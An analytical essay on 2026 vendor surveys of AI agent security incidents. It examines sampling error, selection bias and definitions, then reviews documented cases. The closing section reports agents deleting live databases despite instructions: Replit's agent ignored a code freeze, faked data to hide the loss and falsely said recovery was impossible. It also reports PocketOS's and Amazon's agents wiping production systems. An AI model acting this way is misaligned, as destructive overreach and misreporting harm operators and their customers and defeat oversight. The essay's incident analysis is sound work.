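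The Token and Zenity surveys had much the same design. The alliance ran both online, with 418 respondents in the Token survey and 445 in the Zenity survey. It describes both groups as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations. Each sponsor paid for its survey and wrote the questions with the alliance's analysts. These are the two most similar 2026 surveys on the subject, but their results differ by 18 percentage points.

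### Could the gap be chance?

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly. The margin of error measures how far off it is likely to be:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true share. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true share for about 95 out of 100 such samples. For the Token survey, the calculation is:

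1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418) ≈ 0.046

The 65% therefore has a margin of error of about ±4.6 points, as does Zenity's 47%. Companies that publish a margin of error usually calculate it for a proportion of 50%, which produces the largest margin. The accounting firm EY (2026), for example, reports ±4 points for its survey of 500 security leaders, where the formula gives ±4.4.

The standard error of the gap combines those of the two surveys:

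√(0.65 × 0.35 / 418 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 445) ≈ 0.033

The gap of 0.18 is about 5.4 standard errors. If the true shares were equal, random samples of this size would differ by at least that much roughly once in ten million tries. Rounding doesn't make chance a plausible explanation, because even 64.5% and 47.5% would be five standard errors apart.

Neither sample was random, though, and the formula doesn't cover errors that come from who chose to answer. It also assumes that answers are independent, but colleagues at the same company would tend to report the same incident. Even so, chance would be a plausible explanation only if each survey were worth fewer than 60 independent answers. That would require more colleagues than seem likely to have taken part, so the surveys themselves probably differed in some way.

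### What differed between the two surveys

Some of the gap between Zenity's 47% and Token's 65% may reflect a real rise in incidents, because companies were adopting agents quickly and the Token survey was later. Zenity's respondents answered in September and November 2025, and Token's in January 2026. Both groups described the previous year, so the periods overlap by eight to ten months. For growth to explain the whole gap, at least a third of the organisations without an incident in the earlier period (18 of every 53) would have needed to have one in the two to four months that only the Token survey covers. At the earlier rate of 47% a year, between 10% and 19% of them would have had one in that time.

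The questions may also have differed. If Token's questionnaire mentioned "autonomous workflow", as Token's descriptions suggest, its respondents could have counted failures of ordinary automation that Zenity's respondents would have left out. The alliance obscures any such difference by using "AI agent-related" for both Token's 65% and the 47% on its web page for the Zenity report, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026).

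A survey's other questions can also affect its incident figure. The Zenity survey had a separate question about how often agents exceeded their permissions, so respondents whose agents had done so without causing harm could report it there instead. The Token survey listed "unintended actions in business processes" among the consequences of an incident, which may have led respondents to count such actions as incidents. Without the questionnaires, this is only a guess, but it would lower Zenity's figure and raise Token's, which is consistent with the difference between them.

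Differences in how many organisations used agents can explain little of the gap between the Zenity and Token figures. In the Zenity survey, 5% of organisations used one agent platform, 44% used two or three, and 43% used four or more, so at least 92% used agents. Even if every incident happened in that group, its incident rate would be 51%, 14 points below Token's figure.

The samples may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the companies or the quality of their defences. Kroll, a financial and risk advisory firm, found that 89% of organisations with very low "cyber maturity" had an incident involving AI, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. But at those rates, about half of a sample would have to move from the lowest level to the highest to shift the total by 18 points.

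Growth, wording and the mix of respondents could together explain the gap, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. Anyone who quotes the 65% as the alliance's finding should mention that it also found 47%.

### The other surveys of 2026

Most of the other figures are higher. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces between programs, reported 88% early in the year. *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a November article on the technology news site DIGIT, gives Gravitee's next published figure as 52%. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, also reported 65% in work for Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents.

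Three more figures were published in October. The software company ServiceNow reported 88% for UK firms. The email security company IRONSCALES reported 77% for the past year (*77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year*, 2026). The highest figure, 95%, comes from the cybersecurity company Trellix and concerns "insider" incidents (Pogorelec, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026).

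Two other surveys asked about AI in general. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells identity and login software, combines incidents with near misses. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) covers only near misses.

In the table, "published" marks a publication date, which is later than the fieldwork.

| Sponsor or publisher | Fieldwork | Sample | Event counted | Base | Result |
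|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent-related incident, past year | All respondents | 65% |
| Zenity, with the Cloud Security Alliance | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent, past year | All respondents | 47% |
| The same Zenity survey | As above | As above | Agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | All respondents | 53% |
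| Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) | December 2025 | 750 senior technology staff, US and UK, 250+ employees | Agent-related security or data privacy incident, experienced or suspected, past 12 months | All respondents | 88% |
| Gravitee, as reported by DIGIT | Published November 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders, US and UK | Agent-related security or privacy incident, past 12 months | All respondents | 52% |
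| Cequence, with EMA | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders, 1,000+ employees | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, near misses included | All respondents, whose organisations were deploying or evaluating agents | 65% |
| AvePoint, with Osterman Research | Published June 2026 | 750 managers and executives | Any of seven kinds of agent-related event, past 12 months | All respondents | 88.4% |
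| ServiceNow, as reported by Kelly | Published October 2026 | Cybersecurity leaders | Agent-related security incident, past year | UK firms | 88% |
| IRONSCALES | Published October 2026 | Organisations | "Agentic AI-related" security incident, past year | Organisations surveyed | 77% |
| Trellix, as reported by Pogorelec | Published October 2026 | 600 chief information security officers, 1,000+ employees | Insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system, past 12 months | All companies surveyed | 95% |
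| Okta | Published 2026 | Executives | AI-related security incident or close call, past year | Executives surveyed | 58% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Published 2026 | Organisations | AI near miss | Organisations surveyed | 39% |

The results range from 39% to 95%, and sampling error is small by comparison. EMA's survey has the smallest sample in the table, with 202 respondents, and its margin of error is about ±6.6 points.

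Surveys that define incidents more broadly don't always report higher figures. Okta counted any AI-related incident, including close calls, but its 58% is below the 65% that the Token survey found for agents alone. Okta surveyed executives, who may not hear about incidents that security staff deal with every week. Yet Trellix also surveyed senior people and found 95%. When interpreting any of these figures, it helps to check exactly what respondents were reporting.

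### Scope violations and near misses

EMA's 65% covers respondents who reported that an agent had overstepped, whether or not harm followed. According to TechInformed, 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught before it had a material impact. Just over a third knew of no overstepping, and 1% were unsure.

The near misses would not count as incidents under the European directive, although many would under the American federal definition. EMA's 29% is therefore the better starting point under the European definition, but even that may include costly mistakes that never put data or systems at risk.

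The two 65% figures look quite different on this measure. Since no Token respondent chose "no material impact", all of Token's 65% had consequences of some kind. EMA's nearest equivalent is less than half as high. An impact may have had to be larger to count as "measurable" in EMA's survey, or EMA's respondents may have had fewer harmful incidents.

The Zenity survey shows how much the presentation of a single question can matter. The alliance's press release says that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. On the alliance's web page for the report, the 53% is the share whose agents do so "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% answered "never". The other 39% must have given another answer, such as "rarely", "often" or "don't know", and any who chose "rarely" or "often" have also had agents exceed their permissions.

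Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, gives a much higher figure in the same release, calling scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That is roughly the 92% who did not answer "never". It includes respondents who chose "rarely" or "don't know", and even "occasionally" does not mean "routine". Answers to the same question have therefore been reported as both "more than half" and "nine in ten", and neither describes them very well.

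In the survey, fewer respondents reported a security incident (47%) than reported occasional scope violations (53%), and perhaps far fewer than had any violation at all. Many must therefore have seen an agent exceed its permissions without calling it a security incident.

Near misses are harder to count than incidents because someone has to notice and remember them. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 39% of respondents had an AI near miss, 51% had none and 10% didn't know. Without a "don't know" option, that last group would have had to choose an answer or skip the question. If all of them had skipped it, the near-miss figure would have been 43%.

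### "Insider" incidents

Trellix's 95% is the highest figure in the table, and it is based on an unusual category, insider risk. An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, typically an employee or contractor. Companies increasingly count software as an insider too, because an agent often logs in with an employee's permissions. In the Trellix survey, 78% of the security chiefs included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

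Of the 600 companies, 587 had at least one insider incident, whether or not AI was involved. On average, these companies attributed 43% of their insider incidents to careless or accidental actions by people, 29% to deliberate abuse by people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

With shares like these, a company that has many incidents will almost certainly have at least one that involves AI. If each insider incident has a 28% chance of involving an autonomous system, a company with ten incidents has a 96% chance of at least one such case (1 − 0.72¹⁰). Trellix surveyed companies with more than 1,000 employees, where ten insider incidents in a year would not be unusual if minor carelessness counts.

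The 28% is therefore more informative than the 95% about how much trouble AI causes, although it too depends on security chiefs' estimates. The phrase "other autonomous system" could also include automation that doesn't use a language model. As Pogorelec points out, the 95% covers any linked incident and doesn't show how many were serious.

The ServiceNow and IRONSCALES figures are worded more simply, but "agent-related" leaves some doubt about whose agent was involved. In his comments on the poll, ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, referred to AI developers' agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations. Kelly doesn't say whether respondents counted such attacks. IRONSCALES introduces its 77% with a warning about enterprises' "growing use of AI agents", which suggests that it means the enterprises' own agents.

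### Shares of different groups

Figures can also differ because a writer applies a percentage to the wrong group. In EMA's survey, 29.2% of all 202 respondents felt a measurable impact from agents that had overstepped. That share and the 35.6% who had a near miss add up to the 65% whose agents had overstepped, which confirms that both are shares of the full sample. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports the 29.2% as a share of only the companies whose agents had overstepped, which would be 19% of the sample. The correct share of those companies is 45%.

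Some survey figures cover only certain organisations. CIO Influence reports that half of organisations "with controls in place" had a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident. This can't be read as half of all organisations, because the figure doesn't show whether those without controls had more incidents or fewer. They might well report fewer, because they are less likely to notice them.

The figures also depend on whether the organisations surveyed were running agents. An Economist Enterprise study for the data security company Rubrik included only executives whose organisations had agents in operation, while EMA's survey also included organisations still evaluating the technology. Organisations that are only evaluating agents have few opportunities for an incident, so including them will usually lower the rate.

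### Gravitee's fall from 88% to 52%

In two surveys less than a year apart, Gravitee asked senior technology leaders in the same two countries about agent-related incidents, and the reported rate fell by 36 points. The fall is about 17 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Either incidents became much rarer or the two surveys measured different things.

The 88% covers roughly the calendar year 2025, and the 52% mostly covers 2026. Although a copy of Gravitee's release for the 88% is dated 6 July 2026, which would put the two figures four months apart, the survey firm Opinion Matters collected the answers in December 2025, according to the method note in Gravitee's March release.

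Part of the sample changed between the surveys. The December survey covered 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all at banks and other companies with at least 250 employees. Their jobs ranged from chief information officer to head of platform management. DIGIT describes the later survey's respondents as 900 senior technology leaders across the two countries.

A change in the mix of American and British respondents can't explain the fall. About 660 of the 750 respondents (88%) reported an incident. At most 500 of them were American, so at least 160 of the 250 British respondents, or 64%, reported one. If nothing else had changed, even an entirely British sample would have come out at 64% or more.

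A different mix of industries can't explain the drop either. According to Gravitee, the rate in December was above 80% in every major industry, so no mix of them would average 52%. In the later survey, the highest rate was 66%, in financial services, down from 88.7%. Healthcare fell from more than 90% to 63%. Company sizes and respondents' exact jobs may still have changed, and their effect is unknown.

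The sample for Gravitee's earlier report is a little uncertain. Claw Times, a minor news site, puts it at 919 "executives and practitioners". In the release, Gravitee describes its research with 750 people as "part of" that report, so the report may have drawn on a second group. If the 88% came from that second group, the two surveys differ more than Gravitee's releases suggest.

The most promising explanation is a change in how suspected incidents were treated. Gravitee's 88% is the share of firms that had "experienced or suspected" an incident, and Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* describes it as "confirmed or suspected". DIGIT's article reports that the 52% "had experienced" an incident and does not mention suspected ones.

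If the new question excluded suspected incidents, that change could explain the whole fall, provided about four in ten of the earlier "yes" answers were suspicions only. That is plausible, since many companies can't find out what their agents did. In the later survey, only one in eight could fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier.

The missing word is weak evidence, however. Gravitee left out "suspected" in its March release, where it used the December survey to report that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident. DIGIT or Gravitee may have done the same in November while the question stayed the same.

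A real fall in incidents is possible but would be surprising. DIGIT reports that the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November 2026, while the share of leaders who considered their organisation very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%. More agents and less preparation should, if anything, lead to more incidents. The share of agents that organisations monitor and secure barely moved, from 56% to 57%, so better monitoring probably did not offset this.

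The April comparisons suggest that Gravitee ran another survey between the two, but DIGIT's article doesn't give an incident rate for April. If that rate was also near 50%, most of the change happened within a few months of the December survey, which would strongly suggest that the questionnaire or the sample caused it.

DIGIT reports that 58% of respondents to the later survey had to revoke an agent's access during a live security incident, which is more than the 52% who reported an incident. The 58% may be a share of those with an incident, which would make it 30% of the sample, or some respondents may have been thinking of incidents more than a year old. People may also remember an incident more readily when a question describes a specific response to it, in which case the 52% is too low.

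The two Gravitee figures do not prove that agent incidents are becoming rarer. They would be comparable only if Gravitee had asked similar groups the same question, and there are signs that it did not.

### Numbers that look alike

Four different 2026 figures round to 88%. AvePoint's 88.4% covers seven kinds of event, including poor logging, Gravitee's figure includes suspected incidents, and ServiceNow's applies to UK firms. In IRONSCALES's *The Trust Crisis*, a survey of 128 cybersecurity decision-makers, 88% had at least one incident that undermined trust in digital communications. IRONSCALES blames phishing by attackers who use AI, so its figure doesn't measure incidents involving companies' own agents.

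Osterman Research conducted both the AvePoint survey and the IRONSCALES phishing survey, so a reader who remembers only "Osterman" and "88%" could easily end up with the wrong study. Osterman's *Press mentions* lists coverage of the AvePoint study under several headlines, one of which refers only to "AI security incidents".

Writers have mixed up the sources of some of these numbers. Claw Times attributes an 88% incident rate to a survey by the news site VentureBeat, along with the finding that 82% of executives trust their policies to stop unauthorised agent actions. Intelligibberish attributes both figures to Gravitee's report, which is the more likely source.

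The reports' titles are also easy to confuse. Gravitee's is *State of AI Agent Security 2026* and AvePoint's is *The State of AI 2026*. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) is a different report from Gravitee's, based on its own survey of 160 security and data leaders, who answered 12 multiple-choice questions in August and September 2025.

The two 65% figures also support each other less than they seem to, because EMA's reaches 65% only with near misses included.

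## How much can a vendor-funded online survey tell us about firms in general?

Chance can't explain the 18-point gap between the Token and Zenity surveys, and a margin of error covers only errors due to chance. If a survey's way of finding respondents favours one sort of person, every repeat of the survey will be wrong in the same direction, and the margin of error won't reflect that bias.

The margin-of-error formula only makes sense for a probability sample. Pollsters build one by picking people at random from a list that covers all or almost all of the population, such as every residential address in a country (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). In a non-probability sample, nobody knows what chance each member of the population had of being included. Common examples are online panels that people sign up for and surveys that recruit through social media or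 personal networks.

The Token survey almost certainly used a non-probability sample. No complete list of the world's IT and security professionals exists, and the Cloud Security Alliance mentions no random draw in its press release. It also doesn't say how many people it invited, so readers can't calculate the response rate.

A larger sample wouldn't have corrected for who chose to respond. With 41,800 respondents, the formula would give a margin of error of ±0.5 percentage points instead of ±4.6. But if the invitation appealed mainly to people who had an incident to talk about, the larger survey would overstate the share of firms with incidents just as much as the smaller one.

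In 2015, AAPOR changed its rules to let pollsters publish a measure of precision for a non-probability sample, provided they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR, 2016). Some publish a "credibility interval", which looks like a margin of error but depends on such a model. AAPOR warns in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that the model's assumptions may be hard to validate. The alliance gives no measure of precision in its release, which is better than giving one it couldn't justify.

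The usual margin of error is too narrow even for random samples. Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that also covers errors other than sampling error. Non-probability samples tend to be less accurate than random ones. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2019) compared American surveys on 50 measures of 40 facts whose true values were available from other sources. The probability samples came closest, despite falling response rates, although some researchers dispute that this holds generally. No such benchmark exists for AI agent incidents.

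### Who chooses to answer

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley point out that victims of a crime may be much more or much less likely than other people to answer a survey about it. The same could be true of organisations that have had trouble with an AI agent.

Suppose 1,000 organisations are invited to take a survey, and 480 of them (48%) had an agent incident in the past year. If 20% of those 480 respond but only 10% of the other 520 do, the survey collects 96 responses from the first group and 52 from the second. The published figure will be 96 out of 148, or 65%.

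In general, if r is the true rate and affected organisations are k times as likely to answer, the survey will show:

kr / (kr + 1 − r)

The table works backwards from a published figure of 65%.

| How likely affected organisations are to answer, compared with others (k) | True rate behind a published 65% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely (0.5) | 79% |
| Equally likely (1) | 65% |
| Twice as likely (2) | 48% |
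| Three times as likely (3) | 38% |
| Five times as likely (5) | 27% |

Nobody knows k for the Token survey. It could well be above 1, since a security manager who recently dealt with an agent incident has more reason than most to answer a questionnaire about agents. Organisations that run many agents are also more interested in the subject and more exposed to incidents.

But k could also be below 1. The technical report for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey of businesses by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that organisations with more substantial incidents may be less inclined to take part because they fear for their reputation. DSIT has no direct evidence of this, but the same fear would apply to agent incidents.

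Selection can distort small rates proportionally far more than large ones. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which put the share of victims about ten times higher than estimates that did not rely on surveys. Selection can produce such a gap because, when very few people are affected and they are k times as likely to answer, the survey shows roughly k times the true rate. The effect is weaker at higher rates, so k = 2 turns 48% into 65% rather than 96%. Selection could easily account for the difference between a half and two-thirds, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to make a rare problem look common. For the true rate behind Token's figure to be as low as 10%, affected organisations would have to be about 17 times as likely to answer as others.

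### Incidents that respondents don't know about

Errors in the other direction are just as easy to imagine. If 80% of organisations had an agent incident and about four in five of those noticed, the survey would also show 65%:

0.80 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65

DSIT warns of the same problem in its own survey, because organisations can only report breaches they have detected. The problem may be worse with agents, since a stolen key or an agent's own mistake may leave nothing unusual in the logs. Many organisations in the Token survey had also found agents they hadn't known about, and nobody had been watching those agents for incidents until then. In the Zenity survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that detection and response took hours or even days, but that only covers incidents that organisations eventually detected.

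An organisation counts towards the 65% if it noticed at least one incident. If it has a 50% chance of noticing each incident, it has a 50% chance of being counted after one incident and a 94% chance after four. The organisations that poor detection leaves out of the 65% are therefore mostly those that had only one or two incidents.

A survey also needs respondents who know the answers. DSIT's interviewers ask for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security, but 22% of the businesses they asked still didn't know whether they had insurance against cyber attacks. The alliance describes its respondents only as IT and security professionals, which could include a network engineer in one office of a multinational.

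Selection and poor detection can both affect the same survey. If organisations that know of an incident are twice as likely to answer, and only 81% of affected organisations know, a survey result of 65% implies a true rate of about 59%. The two errors nearly cancel out in this example, but there is no reason to expect that they did in January 2026. With modest changes to the assumptions, the same result would fit true rates from below 40% to 80%.

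### Colleagues, dates and definitions

Several respondents from one employer can also distort the result. Suppose 50 large companies, all with incidents, supplied three respondents each, and the other 268 respondents each came from a different company, 122 of which had incidents. Then 272 of the 418 respondents (65%) would report an incident, but only 172 of the 318 companies (54%) would have had one.

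The example is extreme, but a bias in that direction is plausible. Large companies employ more people who might see the invitation, and in the UK survey 69% of large businesses had a cyber breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. The alliance could settle this by publishing how many different employers the sample includes.

Misremembered dates probably affect the figure less. People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping, so a respondent in January 2026 may have included an incident from November 2024. But companies were using fewer agents then, so there were fewer old incidents to misdate. Respondents may also have forgotten small incidents from early 2025, which would lower the figure.

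Vague definitions are a bigger problem, because they let people report things the researchers never meant to count. Florêncio and Herley describe a US government survey on identity theft in which one respondent tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". The misunderstanding was obvious from that answer, but a "yes" from someone who counted a failed scheduled script as an agent incident would look like any other "yes". If everyone who had a real agent incident reported it, and one in five of the others reported one too, a true rate of 56% would appear as 65%.

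Testing the questions on a few people first can catch some of these misunderstandings. When the polling company Ipsos tested the latest UK questionnaire, respondents struggled with the word "pseudonymisation", so Ipsos removed it. Two security managers could easily disagree about whether a coding assistant is an "AI agent", even though that term looks simpler.

### The missing harmless incidents

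None of the roughly 272 respondents with an incident reported that it had no material impact. This is very unlikely to be chance. If just 2% of affected organisations had only harmless incidents, the chance that a random sample of 272 would include none of them is about 1 in 240.

The UK survey shows how much answers about incidents and their impacts can differ. DSIT asked businesses about a list of breaches and attacks, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". Among those that had at least one, only 30% reported any of the listed impacts, such as extra staff time or lost revenue, and 19% reported a direct outcome such as lost data or a website going down. The figures were this low even though people interviewed by phone had to volunteer "none of these", which interviewers didn't read out as an option.

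The comparison is rough. About half of the affected UK businesses had experienced only phishing, and a fraudulent email does no harm if nobody opens it, whereas an agent is already working inside the company's systems when it makes a mistake.

Even so, the most likely explanation is that respondents counted only events that had done damage. The 65% would then exclude harmless events, and the rate would be higher under a wider definition, such as the US federal one. Selection may also have contributed, because a manager who lost a week cleaning up after an agent may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire than one whose agent put a file in the wrong folder.

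If the list of consequences was broad enough to cover trivial incidents, the 65% figure includes them and is less serious than it looks. The alliance's published results are consistent with either a broad or a narrow list.

### A sponsor who helps write the questions

Token Security could have influenced the result without falsifying anything. Whoever writes a questionnaire decides what counts as an incident, which answers people can choose from, and the order of the questions. Someone who has just spent five minutes answering questions about undiscovered agents may be more likely to blame an agent for an earlier data leak.

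It seems clear that Token influenced the choice of topics. In the press release, Token says its product provides visibility, lifecycle management and least-privilege enforcement. The main findings are that organisations have unknown agents, lack formal processes for shutting agents down, and want better monitoring and permission control. The alliance also reports that 79% of respondents expect "context-aware controls" to be important or very important within two years, and Token's chief executive recommends controls based on an agent's purpose in the same release. Few security professionals seem likely to call such controls unimportant.

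Token has an interest in a high incident figure, though none of this shows that it raised the figure. Florêncio and Herley quote earlier researchers who complained that security vendors collect many of the available statistics despite a "vested interest in under- or over-reporting". After the survey, Token Security (2026) wrote that the results "confirmed what we've suspected", and a company that already suspects the answer can write a leading question without noticing.

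Zenity had much the same interest, though, and the survey it paid for produced 47%, so sponsorship alone doesn't determine the result. Governments influence their surveys too. DSIT had the final say over the UK questionnaire, but it publishes the questionnaire in full, so anyone who suspects a leading question can look it up.

### A random sample of UK businesses

For its latest survey, DSIT had Ipsos draw a random sample from a commercial database of UK businesses. Ipsos interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, nearly all by phone. It called each number at least seven times unless it got an interview, a refusal or proof that the business was ineligible, so that taking part depended less on interest in the subject. It sampled extra medium and large businesses, then weighted the answers to match the real mix of sizes, industries and regions. Each interview covered a whole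 enterprise rather than a single branch.

Ipsos could calculate a meaningful margin of error for this sample. It is at most ±2.6 points for businesses overall. A sample of 2,112 would normally give ±2.1, but the weighting makes the results only as precise as those from about 1,376 equally weighted answers.

Businesses selected at random can still decline to take part. Ipsos completed interviews with only 7% of the businesses it tried, or 13% after allowing for unusable and ineligible records. DSIT found that 43% of businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but by the same selection formula, the true figure would be 27% if affected businesses were twice as likely as others to take part. DSIT points out that a low response rate only creates the potential for bias, and that earlier research, mostly on consumer surveys, often found little connection between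 response rates and bias.

The UK survey has other flaws. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticised DSIT for presenting uncertainty in an overly complex way and asked it to state the margin of error plainly. But unlike the Token survey, the UK survey has enough published detail for outsiders to find such faults.

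DSIT asked businesses two new questions about AI. The first was whether they used AI tools, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. DSIT found that 21% had adopted some, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. It then asked these three groups whether they had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Only 24% did, 38% thought they might introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

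Neither question covers incidents involving AI agents, so the UK survey has no figure to compare directly with the 65%. But it does show that the 65% can't describe UK businesses in general. Even if every business that had adopted AI or was introducing it had had an agent incident, that would be only about 25% of businesses. Some respondents may not have known that their staff used AI, but many would have to be mistaken to explain the gap. Even among large businesses, only 45% had adopted AI tools.

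The impact figures show a similar gap. About 13% of all UK businesses felt an impact from cyber breaches or attacks of any kind (30% of the 43% that had one). In the Token survey, 65% reported consequences from incidents related to agents alone, over much the same period. Definitions explain part of the difference, since a British manager might not call an agent's mistake a cyber security breach. The two surveys also covered very different organisations. Most UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten, and in those only 3% of the people who answered for cyber security had a specific IT role. The respondents to the Token survey were all IT and security professionals.

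The UK government had the same problem with a different survey of security breaches, published from 2012 to 2015, which used a self-selected online sample that leaned towards large businesses. DSIT now rules out any comparison between those results and the current ones. DCMS has taken over the current survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey*, and Ipsos is already working on the 2026/2027 edition. Adding a question about agent incidents would provide a much better estimate for ordinary businesses than any vendor's survey can.

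### What the Token survey is good for

Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the cybercrime surveys they examined is too harsh to apply to the 65%. They mainly criticized estimates of financial losses, where a single invented answer can add billions to the total. When 418 respondents answer a yes-or-no question, one false answer changes the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Florêncio and Herley also worry that liars and exaggerators can outnumber the real victims of a rare crime, but this is much less of a danger when most respondents report an incident.

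Others have defended surveys of this kind for limited purposes. The security specialist Adam Shostack had co-written a book that found security surveys too flawed to be useful as evidence, but in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) he argued for "a small exception". An AAPOR task force, quoted in Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, accepted that such panels are sometimes appropriate, because not all research aims at precise estimates for a population. Token's stated aim of learning about the industry's knowledge, attitudes and opinions is an example of such research.

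The alliance also deserves credit for disclosing Token's role and for leaving the analysis to its own staff. That protects readers against a sponsor who miscounts the answers or hides the awkward ones, but it can't correct a loaded question or an unrepresentative sample, because those problems are already in the data. Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that doesn't disclose its methods. The alliance's press release only partly meets that standard, because it gives the dates, the sample size and the sponsor's role, but not how the alliance found its respondents or exactly what it asked them.

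The survey is good evidence that agent incidents have happened at more than a few companies. About 272 practitioners reported one, and even if a quarter were mistaken or shared an employer with another respondent, around 200 would remain. Their answers also show which harms security teams associate with agents and which problems they want to work on. A security manager can reasonably use the answers to decide what to look for at work, but not to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen company has had an incident.

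## What do documented incidents show?

The published results of the Token survey don't describe any incident from start to finish. Fuller accounts come from cases that became public, often because a customer complained, an employee talked to a journalist or the loss was too large to hide. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 involved an organisation's own agent or AI tool and are documented well enough to compare. In three, the agent itself reportedly did the damage, and in the other two, attackers exploited an AI tool or the access that someone had given it.

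### Agents that deleted databases

Replit sells a coding agent that builds programs from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it over 12 days. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. It deleted his live database anyway and then made up data to hide the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

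The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit did not dispute what had happened. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and an investigation.

Masad's list of fixes shows what had gone wrong. Replit introduced an automatic separation between development databases, where programmers try things out, and production databases, which hold the live data, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Before that, an agent doing development work could reach the live data, and the only safeguard was Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code. A code freeze written in a chat window is a request to the model and doesn't change what the agent's credentials allow.

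PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, suffered more lasting damage in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, write that the agent ran into a problem with a credential and responded by sending a destructive command to the live system. The command deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

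PocketOS had intended the agent to work only on a test copy, but the agent's command deleted live data, so its credential must have allowed this. Reservations disappeared, and rental businesses lost access to their customer and payment records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, so PocketOS permanently lost some recent data. Its founder blamed a wider habit of connecting agents to live systems before building proper controls.

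At least four companies were involved: PocketOS, the maker of Cursor, Anthropic, and Railway, which hosted the live system. They are easy to confuse. The summary attached to Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", although a different company makes it. Each of the car rental businesses had an outage, but the agent belonged to their supplier, and some may never have learned that an agent was involved. If their IT managers had later answered a survey about agent incidents, they could have given different answers about the same nine-second deletion.

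A television production may have had a similar loss in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. If the report is accurate, this agent also had enough access to destroy the work it was supposed to help with.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder reports in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had played a role. By this account, the agent chose to delete and rebuild part of the live environment while dealing with a technical problem.

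Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the newspaper's report, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

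Both accounts could be true. An engineer's role can be too broad, and an agent using that role can choose a drastic repair. Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or by hand, and a person with the same role could indeed have deleted the environment. But if an experienced engineer would not have tried to fix the fault that way, the agent added a risk of its own, which better access controls would only have contained. Neither account establishes what an experienced engineer would have done. Amazon also has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company sells subscriptions to the tool and has set an internal target of 80% weekly use.

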